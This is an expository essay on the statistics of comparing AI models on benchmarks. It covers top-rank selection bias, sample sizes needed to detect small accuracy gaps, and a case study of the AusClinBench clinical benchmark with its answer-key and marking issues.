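The top-ranked model's score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose that 30 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and take a test of 1,000 questions, where the standard error is 0.95 points. If their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 92%, which is 2.04 standard errors (1.9 points) above the true value. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 between models, the excess would be about 1.4 points.

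The usual interval does not account for this selection. If errors are independent, the top model's interval contains its true accuracy only if none of the 30 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The probability of this is 0.975³⁰, or 47%. The bias is smaller when models differ in ability, and it almost disappears if one is far ahead of the rest. Mogstad and colleagues cite work by Andrews and others on estimating the value of whatever ranks first. For a benchmark, the simplest solution is to test the leader again on new questions and report the new score.

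### How many questions a one-point gap needs

To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability in a 5% test, the number of questions has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per question / δ²

For a paired test of right-or-wrong answers, that variance is roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree. If two models have accuracies around 90% and disagree on 8% of the questions, as in the example, a gap of one point requires these numbers:

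| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Paired test, one planned comparison | about 6,300 |
| Unpaired test | about 14,100 |
| Paired test at the strictest Holm threshold for 435 pairs | about 17,700 |
| Non-overlapping 95% intervals | about 20,000 |

The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a paired test needs only about 700 questions to detect a three-point gap. With 1,000 questions, it can reliably detect a gap of 2.5 points. A macro average over categories of unequal size needs more questions. If the disagreement rate is the same in every category, the five-category example is as precise as a simple average over about 204 questions, so each category would have to be about 31 times as large to detect a one-point gap.

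Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, but the stated assumptions (variances of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. The same error affects an example with 198 questions, where going from one run to ten per model lowers the detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points, not from 13.2 to 7.5 as Miller reports. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, but that is not enough to detect the one-point gaps that separate many adjacent models on leaderboards.

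### AusClinBench: the overlap rule in practice

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Five questions have no definite answer and do not count towards accuracy, which leaves at most 137 per model. Before the first run, Epstein decided to call two models separated if their 95% Wilson intervals did not overlap. As a check, the study compared every pair of models using an exact McNemar test with Holm's correction.

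The overlap rule separated 155 of the 378 pairs, and the paired tests separated 154. Epstein does not say how many pairs both methods separated, so their results may differ for individual pairs. Both gave the same results for the six best models tested through the same interface. Neither separated any two of the top five, which scored from 82.2% to 92.7%, and both separated the sixth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the top two but not from the other three.

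The close match does not show that overlap is generally a good substitute for a paired test. With 378 pairs, Holm's strictest threshold corresponds to a z of 3.82. Non-overlap requires nearly the same z, 3.92, for two models with equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5. The overlap rule is too strict for one pair, but it probably happened to be about right for 378. Epstein does not report the correlations. With two or three models the rule would be far too strict, and with uncorrelated results it would be more lenient than Holm.

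The rank ranges from the published intervals can also be wide. GPT-6 Astra Pro has the highest score, and its interval is entirely above those of 22 models, so its range under the overlap rule is 1 to 6. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the seventh-highest score of the 28 models, at 79.6%. Two models' intervals are entirely above its interval and nine are entirely below, so its range is 3 to 19.

Models that are "not separated" may still differ in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5 are 10.5 points apart, and an unpaired test of this pair alone gives a p-value of 0.008. Someone who had planned only this comparison could reasonably conclude that the first model is better, but not someone who noticed the pair while reading the table.

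### Errors that no interval covers

Parser errors, leaked questions, wrong answer keys and unequal prompting can all shift the scores, and a larger test does not reduce the shift.

If a model saw some of the questions during training, its score may overstate its ability. Epstein kept 112 of the 142 questions private for this reason. Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publication gave them no obvious advantage. But the public questions may be harder, and Epstein notes that the comparison is not a test for leaks.

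An error in the answer key doesn't cancel out of the comparison between two models if it marks one wrong and the other right. The key for one AusClinBench question came from a 2017 source that a newer guideline had replaced. It marked 19 models wrong for giving the current answer and 8 right for giving the old one. The error changed each model's score by 0.7 points, but it changed the difference between two models with opposite marks by 1.5 points.

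Marking rules can change how models rank. AusClinBench originally marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording. After Epstein replaced free text with a list of options on nine questions, scores rose by 0.3 points for one model and 4.8 for another. The easier format may explain part of the rise, but the change was large enough to reorder close competitors.

Prompts and settings may also differ between models. Three of the 28 models ran through a different service, which did not enforce the answer format or let Epstein set the temperature. The table lists these three separately. Chandrahas could not determine whether the nine MMLU scores came from one evaluation setup or from each developer's own. With 14,042 questions, each Wilson interval has a half-width under 0.8 points, so even a small difference in prompting could produce a "significant" gap.
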